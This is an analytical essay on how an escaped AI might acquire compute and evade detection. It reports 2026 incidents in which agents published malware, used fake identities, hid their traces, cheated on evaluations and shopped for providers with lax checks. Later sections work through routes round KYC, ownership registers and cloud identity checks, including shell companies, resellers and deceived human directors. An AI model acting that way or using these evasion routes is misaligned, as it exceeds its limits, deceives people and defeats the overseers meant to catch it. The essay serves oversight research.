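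Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, did worse. It would have missed the most worrying incident, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions can evidently be wrong for the same reasons as the model.

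### A refusal and an alarm in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own agents much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned acts by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

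Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 acts, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are rough guides at best, because most of the acts belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents built on what it had left behind.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, which other agents working on the same exercise found and used.

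AISI's security team noticed the agent's conduct on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The agent had been using the network to get round restrictions at GitHub, which hosts the project, so its attempt to evade GitHub's restrictions alerted AISI. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The conduct had started on 25 July and gone on for up to three days, and AISI admits that monitoring designed to watch the test live could have caught it sooner.

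In this case too, different parties saw different things. The maintainer saw code that should not be accepted, and AISI saw a strange flow of data. GitHub learned from AISI what the agents had done and confirmed that some of it broke its terms of service. Nobody outside AISI could have known that the code's author, its supporters and the later users of the accounts were all AI agents in one test.

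If other agents can reuse an account after the agent that opened it is gone, stopping that agent isn't enough, and somebody also has to find and close the account. People who run networks of fake accounts pass them on deliberately. Reuse also makes agents easier to trace, since an investigator who finds one account can follow it to everyone who has used it.

### What the agents were after

No investigation found an agent building up resources for itself. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were trying to get past the hacking evaluation. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its agents, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

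OpenAI's agents came closest to an exception. Some stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began looking for access, credentials and information that might be useful to what they called the "collective" or "swarm". Nothing else in the 2026 record looks as much like accumulation. But the agents' common purpose was still to pass the test, and several refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

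They went outside mostly because the exercises were hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going, in many cases for days, because they wrongly believed the grading system would also check how they had got it.

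This fits 80,000 Hours' suggestion that an AI might want outside resources just to finish its current task. An AI with a very hard task, no good way to give up and no clear limit on where it may look could start acquiring them. These tests were far too short to show whether it would continue for months, since each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

The evidence on whether AI agents try to hide their activity is mixed. AISI's agent disguised its identity and removed traces of its activity when challenged. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, which do not include AISI's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were conspicuous, taking thousands of actions over a few days. An AI trying to stay unnoticed would presumably do much less, and Hugging Face might then have taken far longer to detect it.

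It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that view in September, and now thinks the models were reckless in pursuit of the task and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real.

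The change rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its original run, after editing what it saw so that the internet looked more obviously real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

Newer models still take severely harmful actions, but less often. In a test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models correctly said, before acting, that they were in a simulation.

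Google, by contrast, does not regard Gemini's conduct as misalignment. It says Gemini mistook the three companies for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they were real.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary use. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same exercises could fall more than a hundredfold. An AI that had escaped its developer would not necessarily keep those protections, so the tests with reduced safeguards may be a better guide to the case described in the weakest-link argument, but they are a poor guide to how often that case would arise.

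### Learning who checks at the door

The Mythos 5 incident includes a small example of an AI finding a less demanding provider. The model needed an account with an outside service to continue its task. Services that required verification turned it away. It tried and failed to get money to meet a requirement, and ended up with a provider that did not require verification.

This is a very simple form of provider arbitrage, and it may not strictly qualify, since the model was looking for a way past an obstacle and not necessarily for a provider that would fail to notice misuse. But it bears on whether an AI could tell lax providers from careful ones. The AI in the earlier example needed months to identify the lax provider, because a customer can't see how closely a provider monitors it. Sign-up checks are visible to the customer, so Mythos 5 could sort providers by them within a single run,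 and a refusal from one provider didn't hurt its chances with the next.

A supplier that is easy to join may still watch its customers closely. Mythos 5 used its new account to publish the malicious software in a public registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The registry did its own job quickly and correctly, but Anthropic did not connect the episode with its model until the July review.

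OpenAI's agents could also fail often and still succeed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack went nowhere. The few that worked were enough. But the failures made the attack easier to detect, because Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting many separate signals, and thousands of failures in one company's systems produce many signals. If the agents had spread the same attempts evenly over a hundred companies that did not share information, each would have seen fewer than 200.

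Verification had already looked like an obstacle for AI agents in 2025. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without help, using 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models could rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI, where the benchmark was developed, later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

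Those models are now well out of date, and the incidents of 2026 are only a rough substitute for repeating the tests. The incidents suggest that a check can still stop a much more capable model at the supplier that applies it, but not at the next supplier. AISI's agent had less trouble where checks were light. It got its invented people onto GitHub, and the deception failed only when a human maintainer looked at the code they were recommending.

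## Replacing banned accounts across cloud and AI providers

A user whose account is banned can often open another, at the same provider or a different one. Doing this repeatedly is called account replacement, or account hopping. The easier it is, the less an AI loses when one provider detects it. Most of the evidence concerns account replacement by people and companies, some of which went through thousands of accounts in 2026.

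### Three forms of replacement

The simplest way to replace a banned account is to return to the same provider under another name. The provider then mistakes the banned customer for a new one, although it has records of both accounts and could in principle match them without outside help. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operators regained access within days, and within weeks they were using new subscriptions under new identities.

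An actor can also hold accounts with several providers at once, so that a ban interrupts only part of its work and each provider sees only part of what it does. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to write fake daters' conversations, and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. In two weeks, about 4,700 of these fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The deception was not visible in any single exchange with Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen a China-linked group pool accounts for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

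The last form is buying access from a reseller, which keeps a pool of accounts and passes its customers' requests through them. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the provider sees only the reseller's server and does not know who the users are or where they live. If the provider bans an account, the reseller replaces it, and the customer may not notice. Anthropic looked into one account because somebody had used it to write a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus, and found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

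### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February

The best-documented case involves distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. Distillation is common and not illegal, but Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

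Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses, but in September three US security agencies also named them in an advisory, along with Alibaba and two others. The Next Web covered the advisory in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The companies got access through resellers, whose networks spread the traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

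Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to identify the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic traced requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek through metadata, the technical data that accompanies a request. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which had used several types of account, making its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm Anthropic's suspicions.

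The requests also looked odd in bulk. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but Anthropic received variations of the same one tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts.

### How size protects a network and exposes it

A network of 20,000 accounts hardly suffers when it loses one. But every account is also something that an investigator can compare with all the others. Suppose that any two accounts in a network of *n* have a chance *p* of sharing a detail that links them, such as a payment card. The expected number of links is then

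p × n(n − 1)/2

If *p* is one in a million, a network of 100 accounts will probably have no links, since it contains only 4,950 pairs. A network of 20,000 accounts has about 200 million pairs and should have about 200 links.

Those 200 links would involve at most 400 accounts, or 2% of the network, so the provider would know that the network existed long before it could shut the network down. If *p* were one in 10,000, each account would have two links on average, and about 80% of the accounts would form one connected cluster if the links fell at random. The provider could then find most of the network by following links from any account in that cluster. But a network of 100 accounts would have only about a 40% chance of containing any links.

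In practice, links between accounts tend to cluster. An operator may pay for one batch of accounts with one card and the next batch with another, so the provider finds one batch at a time. Something like this seems to have happened with Alibaba. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the company, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

### What changed by September

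Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but the bans and the publicity in February didn't end the practice.

The September figures also show how differently operators spread their traffic:

| Operator | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
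|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | At least 770,000 | At least 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

The last column shows averages, which hide a lot of variation between accounts. Still, a person could easily send Claude six requests a day, so a provider looking only for unusually busy accounts would probably have missed Moonshot's.

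Zhipu's campaign included something close to provider arbitrage. The company wanted to copy models' hacking skills and first tried Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up on it when its safeguards spoiled the results. Employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. These safeguards were visible to the customer, like the sign-up checks that Mythos 5 ran into.

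Reselling access to AI models has become an industry. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes separate businesses that acquire accounts, supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, create false credentials and handle payments. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* argues that each new control by the American companies has produced new suppliers who get around it. Many of the customers have ordinary motives. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand partly to researchers in countries where the official services are unavailable, and to prices meant for large companies. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with American models.

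Markovic reports that in eight days of scanning, the security firm Team Cymru found 10,867 servers run by resellers, and that the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could have shut most of them down. But all except 58 of them ran one of two programs, which presumably made them much easier to find. Team Cymru gave the servers' addresses to the affected AI companies.

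Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and act against all the accounts together, instead of banning them one by one. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Google's threat group recommends that AI providers analyse data about the networks that account-pooling services use.

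### Free trials before AI agents

Mass account replacement is older than capable AI agents. In January 2023, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It described a South African group that used free trials to mine cryptocurrency at cloud companies' expense. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019 and counted more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at one company, Heroku. At the peak, in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

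Tech Newsday's *Hackers exploit GitHub, Heroku and Buddy services to mine crypto* (2022) reports that the group made a tiny profit from each account, in a currency that was only marginally worth mining. The security firm Sysdig, which uncovered the scheme in October 2022, estimated that a free GitHub account cost the platform $15 a month, according to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*. The group also left bills unpaid, but one of the largest that Unit 42 found was for $190.

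Sysdig identified about 2,000 accounts at Heroku, roughly 2% of the number that Unit 42 counted a few months later. The counts may cover different periods, but Unit 42 also had much better evidence, with more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own data. An investigator who sees only what the accounts do may badly underestimate how many there are.

### What carries over to an AI

The companies that Anthropic accused had staff, money and a government that did not pursue them. When American officials complained about distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. An AI that nobody controlled could hardly count on such tolerance from a government that knew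 about it.

An AI's ability to handle the unexpected, such as a new form or a question from a fraud team, would probably help it more than its speed and patience. Those may add little, since PurpleUrchin's fairly simple software could already open accounts faster than any person.

The closest evidence comes from an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia. The group used AI workflows to choose and register web domains, set up hosting, and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions. This suggests that an AI can do much of the routine work of replacing lost infrastructure, but here it worked for a person who could provide any money and identification the suppliers required.

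Resellers could partly make up for an AI's lack of a legal identity, because they have already gone through the provider's checks and may require little more than payment from their own customers.

But resellers are risky suppliers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them by sending the same questions to each reseller and to the official service. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, the difference between the two groups could be chance. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The tests could not establish the cause, which might be a different model, altered instructions or something more innocent.

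A reseller of this kind can also read everything that passes through it, including the AI's plans if the AI's own reasoning runs on the resold model. Anthropic says that resellers often save these exchanges, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought some to train its models. The AI would be hidden from the provider but would leave a full record with the reseller, though a reseller that profits from not asking questions may never read it.

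Some of the signals that exposed the distillation campaigns would not work against an AI, because it has no senior staff with public profiles and no published product plans. Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and reused servers could still link its accounts. For example, Anthropic connected the account with the smallpox-related grant application to a banned group of accounts because both had used the same intermediary servers.

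An AI might also need far fewer accounts than the distillers did. Bollinger and colleagues' very active agent produces about five million tokens a day. If each exchange yields 1,000 tokens, that is 5,000 exchanges a day, which would take about six accounts at Alibaba's rate of use or about 900 at Moonshot's. With six accounts there are only 15 pairs to compare, so the scale that helped expose the distillers would not expose a single agent. It could expose a thousand such agents, which together would send more requests than Alibaba did on its busiest day.

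### Queries and rented machines

All this concerns access to a model that someone else runs. Replacing banned accounts works very well for this kind of access, because each answer is complete within seconds or minutes and the customer keeps it even if the account is later banned.

Account closures disrupt long jobs on rented computers more than they disrupt asking questions. If a provider has a 10% chance each day of closing an account, the account lasts ten days on average, but a job that needs 30 days without interruption has only a 4% chance of finishing (0.9³⁰).

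PurpleUrchin's results also suggest that free accounts are a poor way to get large amounts of computing power. The group could use many small, separate allowances because mining divides easily into small pieces. Running or training a large AI model takes specialised chips that work closely together, which thousands of trial accounts do not provide. Providers also have a stronger commercial reason to check customers who want such chips, since an unpaid bill could be far larger than $190.

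An agent that regularly saved its work could resume it elsewhere after an account closure, losing only what it had done since the last save. But it should still expect about three closures over 30 days. After each one, it would have to find another supplier with enough spare chips, pass that supplier's checks and move its work there.

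## Shell companies and checks on who the customer is

An AI that needs a lot of computing power for a month will probably have to look like a business. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that large orders of specialised chips usually go through a sales team. The sales team will want to know who will pay. An AI has no legal identity of its own, but it might be able to use a company's.

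The law treats a company as a person that can sign contracts, hold bank accounts, own property and go to court. A shell company has this legal identity and little else. In their study *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger could get one. They put the price at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and the wait at a few hours or days. Most shell companies are lawful, and many hold shares in other companies.

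When a supplier bans an account, the company that held it survives and can apply to the next supplier with the same bank account and trading history. The company can also outlast the people who run it, since directors can resign and owners can sell. Most importantly, it can hide who controls it, so investigators who trace a payment may reach the company and get no further. But a company that uses its own name everywhere makes its accounts very easy to link.

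A company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Egan and Heim quote an American definition that covers any individual who exercises substantial control over the company, directly or indirectly, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The European Union also uses a 25% threshold, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). If an AI ran a company through a person who owned it on paper, that person could truthfully name herself as the owner, but the ownership form would have no place to list the AI.

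### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

People usually buy shell companies from incorporation agents, who file the papers and pay the registry's fee. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects every country to make sure its authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. Findley and colleagues argue that in practice whether authorities can do this depends on the agents, because police powers stop at the border and, at the time of the study, hardly any registries recorded beneficial owners.

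In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed by email as 21 fictitious consultants. They asked 3,773 agents in 182 countries what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need to provide. The original count was 7,466 requests, but a later paper gives 7,146. Some of the consultants' profiles seemed harmless, while others included details that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the profiles to agents at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the profiles.

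Of the replies, 48% did not ask for properly certified identification, and 22% did not ask for any. The team ran the experiment again in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*:

| Outcome of a request | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
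| Agent wanted certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Agent wanted uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer who wanted an anonymous company would have had to ask about 11 agents in the first round and 10 in the second. The difference is slight and the two pools of agents were not the same, so it may mean nothing. But there is no sign that a decade of new rules had made anonymous companies harder to buy. (The figures count offers by email, and some agents might have asked for a passport before they finished the job.)

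Anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens, which most people would not expect. In the first round, it took around 10 requests to get one in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in tax havens. American agents ignored 78% of requests, but when they offered to do business, they asked for no identification in 274 of 336 replies (82%).

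Rich countries had spent years pressing the tax havens to tighten their rules, and had done less about their own. Licensing the agents seems to work, since several countries that regulate them had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not. A country's formal standing is a poorer guide to how its agents behave. Sharman (2014), in a short account of the experiment also called *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no relation between agents' behavior and their country's FATF rating. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found what they consider a relatively strong relation with a broader index of each country's laws, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

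So an AI that chose a jurisdiction by its reputation and went straight to a tax haven would have had worse odds of finding a lax incorporation agent than one that tried the United States. This would hardly have slowed it down, because software can send 25 emails as easily as 10. As with the sign-up checks that Mythos 5 ran into, an AI can see at once whether an agent is lax, and a refusal does it little harm. The researchers wrote to the same agents again after at least three months and still got their data.

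Even obvious warning signs about a customer mostly made little difference to the agents, although they replied less often to consultants with apparent links to terrorism. Telling agents about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra made them less likely to. So an AI with a slightly odd story might not have stood out.

### Ownership records in America and Europe

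The United States tried to fill the gap with a central record of company owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 a Treasury rule required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies, fewer than one in a thousand of those originally covered (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the government will also delete what Americans had already reported.

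American banks must still ask a company about its beneficial owners when it opens an account, so forming an anonymous American company is easier than opening a bank account for it. Now that the Treasury has narrowed the reporting rule, it must also revise the banks' duty, but it has not yet done so.

In Europe the registers still exist, but fewer people can see them. A 2018 EU law opened them to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this infringed the owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and at least eight countries immediately suspended public access. In September 2026 the court also ruled, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, a Latvian case, that a country may not give the public unconditional online access to shareholders' personal data.

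Under EU rules from 2024, people outside the authorities and the regulated professions can look at a register if they show a legitimate interest. The law presumes that journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering have one, and so do people who may do business with the company. A cloud provider could presumably qualify as a potential business partner. But most countries are late. In September 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported full compliance by the July deadline. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had since moved from law to working access, and that eleven of these countries had taken no new step. Austria allows 12 working days to decide on a request, which is a long time for a provider that opens accounts in minutes.

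Britain still campaigns for public registers of company owners. Its own register used to accept entries without checking them, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues cite one that listed the owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* describes the register as much enhanced.

Disclosure may deter some people with something to hide. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its public register, the country lost more companies than it gained for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU sees this as a sign of how much secrecy Luxembourg had offered. But the pandemic also began that year, and some of the owners may have moved to another country rather than been deterred.

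### A company that software controls

Some lawyers think a company might not need a human owner. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that a limited liability company (LLC) runs largely on a private contract called an operating agreement. A founder could write an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control the LLC, which is a legal person, even though the program itself is not. The model law that several American states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern read it as letting the agreement override that rule.

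Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took this as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that such companies would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody for a court to punish is most useful. The company's identity would also hide that no human was in charge. He doubted that any one government could prevent this, because countries and states compete for incorporation fees and a company can easily move its registration.

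The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, and that they do not allow an LLC to continue indefinitely without members. No court seems to have settled the matter.

Even if Bayern is right, a company with no human owner would be of little use to an AI that wanted to avoid notice. A bank that asked who controlled the company would get no name, which would stand out much more than a false one. Ordinary company law already allows a less conspicuous arrangement, in which a human owns the company and does what the AI asks.

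Any route leaves some steps that software cannot easily do by itself. Somebody has to appear as the first owner or director, somebody has to show identification to a bank, and an agent or a registry has to accept the papers. Each of these people is a possible witness, but some would know much more than others. One incorporation agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given." An agent who asked for no documents can offer the police little more than an email address and a payment record.

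A director who takes instructions every week knows how she got the job, what the company does and that she has never met her employer. The bank knows less about the employer but sees the money move, and it has a legal duty to report suspicions. An AI could probably do without an incorporation agent who is likely to talk, but it would have much more trouble doing without a director and a bank.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

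Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the United States apply the banks' approach to computing providers. Before a customer used more than a set amount of computing power, the provider would verify the company, its senior staff and its beneficial owners, and ask in broad terms what the computing was for. The provider would then watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. In a footnote, they also consider an AI that seeks computing power for itself, and want providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

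That check would stop an AI without a company but not one with a shell company. Egan and Heim list shell companies among the ways to get round their scheme. They hoped the ownership reports due from January 2024 would help, but the Treasury has since abolished them for American companies.

The amount of computing that triggers the check is a bigger obstacle. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only the training of very large models would reach. Bollinger and colleagues' very active agent writes about five million tokens a day. Suppose that its model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, at two operations per parameter. The agent then needs

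2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁸ operations a day

and would take about 270,000 years to reach the threshold. If reading its input took 100 times as much computing as writing, 2,700 such agents would still need a year. A check at this level might catch an AI that was training a successor, but it would miss one that only wanted to keep running. Egan and Heim left the computing that goes into running models outside the scope of their proposal.

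Heim and Egan also wanted the government to monitor smaller users by collecting figures every six months on how much computing each region bought. This could reveal a surge of demand from one country, but a single agent's use would be too small to notice in the total. For customers close to the threshold, they suggested that providers share information so that nobody could split a large job between several of them.

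According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify any beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, including those who came through resellers. The government could have ordered a cloud company to close a malicious customer's account. Because the rule focused on foreign customers, an AI operating through an American company with an American owner would presumably have avoided most of its requirements.

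The department meant to finish the rule by the end of 2024. In spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. By then the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend American export controls from the sale of chips to their use through the cloud, and the bill was before the Senate. In June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

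In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a different rule under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

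This gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their larger customers, which is new. But the rule concerns the parent company's location, so it would not cover an AI operating through a small consultancy in Dublin.

Providers can miss cases like that of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. According to Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. An AI would not publish such documents, so journalists could not discover its use of a cloud service this way.

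### When the owner is real

The hardest case for an identity check is a customer who answers every question truthfully. Suppose an AI, posing as a person, remotely hires a woman as founding director of a small data-analysis firm. She registers the firm in her own name, shows the bank her own passport and rents servers with the firm's card.

This company would get past licensed agents, a perfect register and a strict cloud provider. Those checks would catch a stolen identity or a person under sanctions, and might catch someone who already fronts for thirty other firms. A careful bank could ask the director to explain her business and find that she can't, but many honest founders also explain their business badly, and the AI could prepare her for the question.

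The arrangement itself would not look unusual either, because incorporation agents commonly supply "nominee" directors and shareholders, who lend their names to a company that somebody else runs. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) analyses how criminals abuse these services to hide who controls a company. Nominees normally have human clients, so one working for an AI may see no reason to suspect it.

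The provider and the bank can still check what the company does later. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would compare actual use with the stated purpose, and it might question a data-analysis firm that ran language models day and night. The bank might see income from hundreds of small online jobs go straight to computing companies, with no wages paid except the director's. By 2026 many honest start-ups would look much the same, so these signs could justify calling the company but would hardly justify closing its account.

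The telephone call to the director could be very useful because a real person would answer. If the AI had deceived her, she would probably cooperate once she understood what had happened, and she has the legal power to close the company's accounts that afternoon. If she had guessed the truth and liked the pay, she would have a reason to keep quiet, but she would also be easy to find and answerable for what the company did. The identity check makes an investigation much quicker if anything later goes wrong, although it does not expose the AI at the start.

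The AI also has to trust its director. She could empty the bank account and disappear, and the AI could not take her to court. It might limit that loss by spreading its money over ten companies with ten directors, but any of them could report it. If each has a 1% chance a month of going to the bank or the police, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 70%, compared with 11% for a single director. Using one director for all ten companies would keep the chance at 11%, but her name would be on every company, and any two suppliers that compared their customers could find the match.

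## Permissive jurisdictions and the computing capacity they hold

A company can rent its servers in a different country from the one where it is registered. So an AI looking for permissive jurisdictions doesn't have to find one country that is lax about everything.

A jurisdiction can be permissive in at least three ways. Some countries don't require suppliers to identify their customers, which makes it easier to open an account. In some, police and companies ignore complaints from abroad, so a customer can keep an account long after someone complains about it. In others, the law gives suppliers no clear basis for sharing what they know, so the next supplier never hears about the complaint.

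Jurisdictions are often strict in one respect and permissive in another. In spring 2026 American cloud companies still had no binding duty to identify their customers, yet American authorities seize foreign hosts' websites and freeze their assets. A bank in the European Union must find out who owns a company, but privacy law limits who else may learn it. A European cloud provider with a suspicious customer might well call its lawyers before warning a competitor in another country. Germany prosecutes hosts that tolerate abuse, but one of them operated there anyway. In 2020 prosecutors in Koblenz charged eight people over that company, the subject of *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021).

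### Where an abuse-tolerant host kept its servers

Hosting companies are a good test of how much location matters because they handle complaints so differently. According to *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016), vigilant hosts often remove malicious content within hours of its discovery, while others respond slowly and selectively or, like bulletproof hosts, seemingly not at all. Margins on cheap shared hosting are so low that even an honest company is unlikely to make security a priority.

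The best view inside a bulletproof host comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. They seized more than seven years of its records, which Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, a Caribbean island known for offshore banking, but it had no network of its own anywhere. It ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, mostly without a formal reseller agreement. Customers dealt only with MaxiDed, and the hosting companies only with the merchants.

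The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Moldova had the most abuse-tolerant ones, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Dutch police do act on foreign requests. They seized an Italian internet provider's server at the request of American authorities, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*. But a request has to name the right server and customer. When Noroozian and colleagues checked public address records for a sample of MaxiDed's servers, 76% showed no sign that the hosting company had passed the address on to anyone, and none mentioned MaxiDed.

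A lax company in one country could supply an AI with machines from careful firms in several other countries. Counting only the servers in permissive countries would therefore underestimate the computing capacity such a company can offer.

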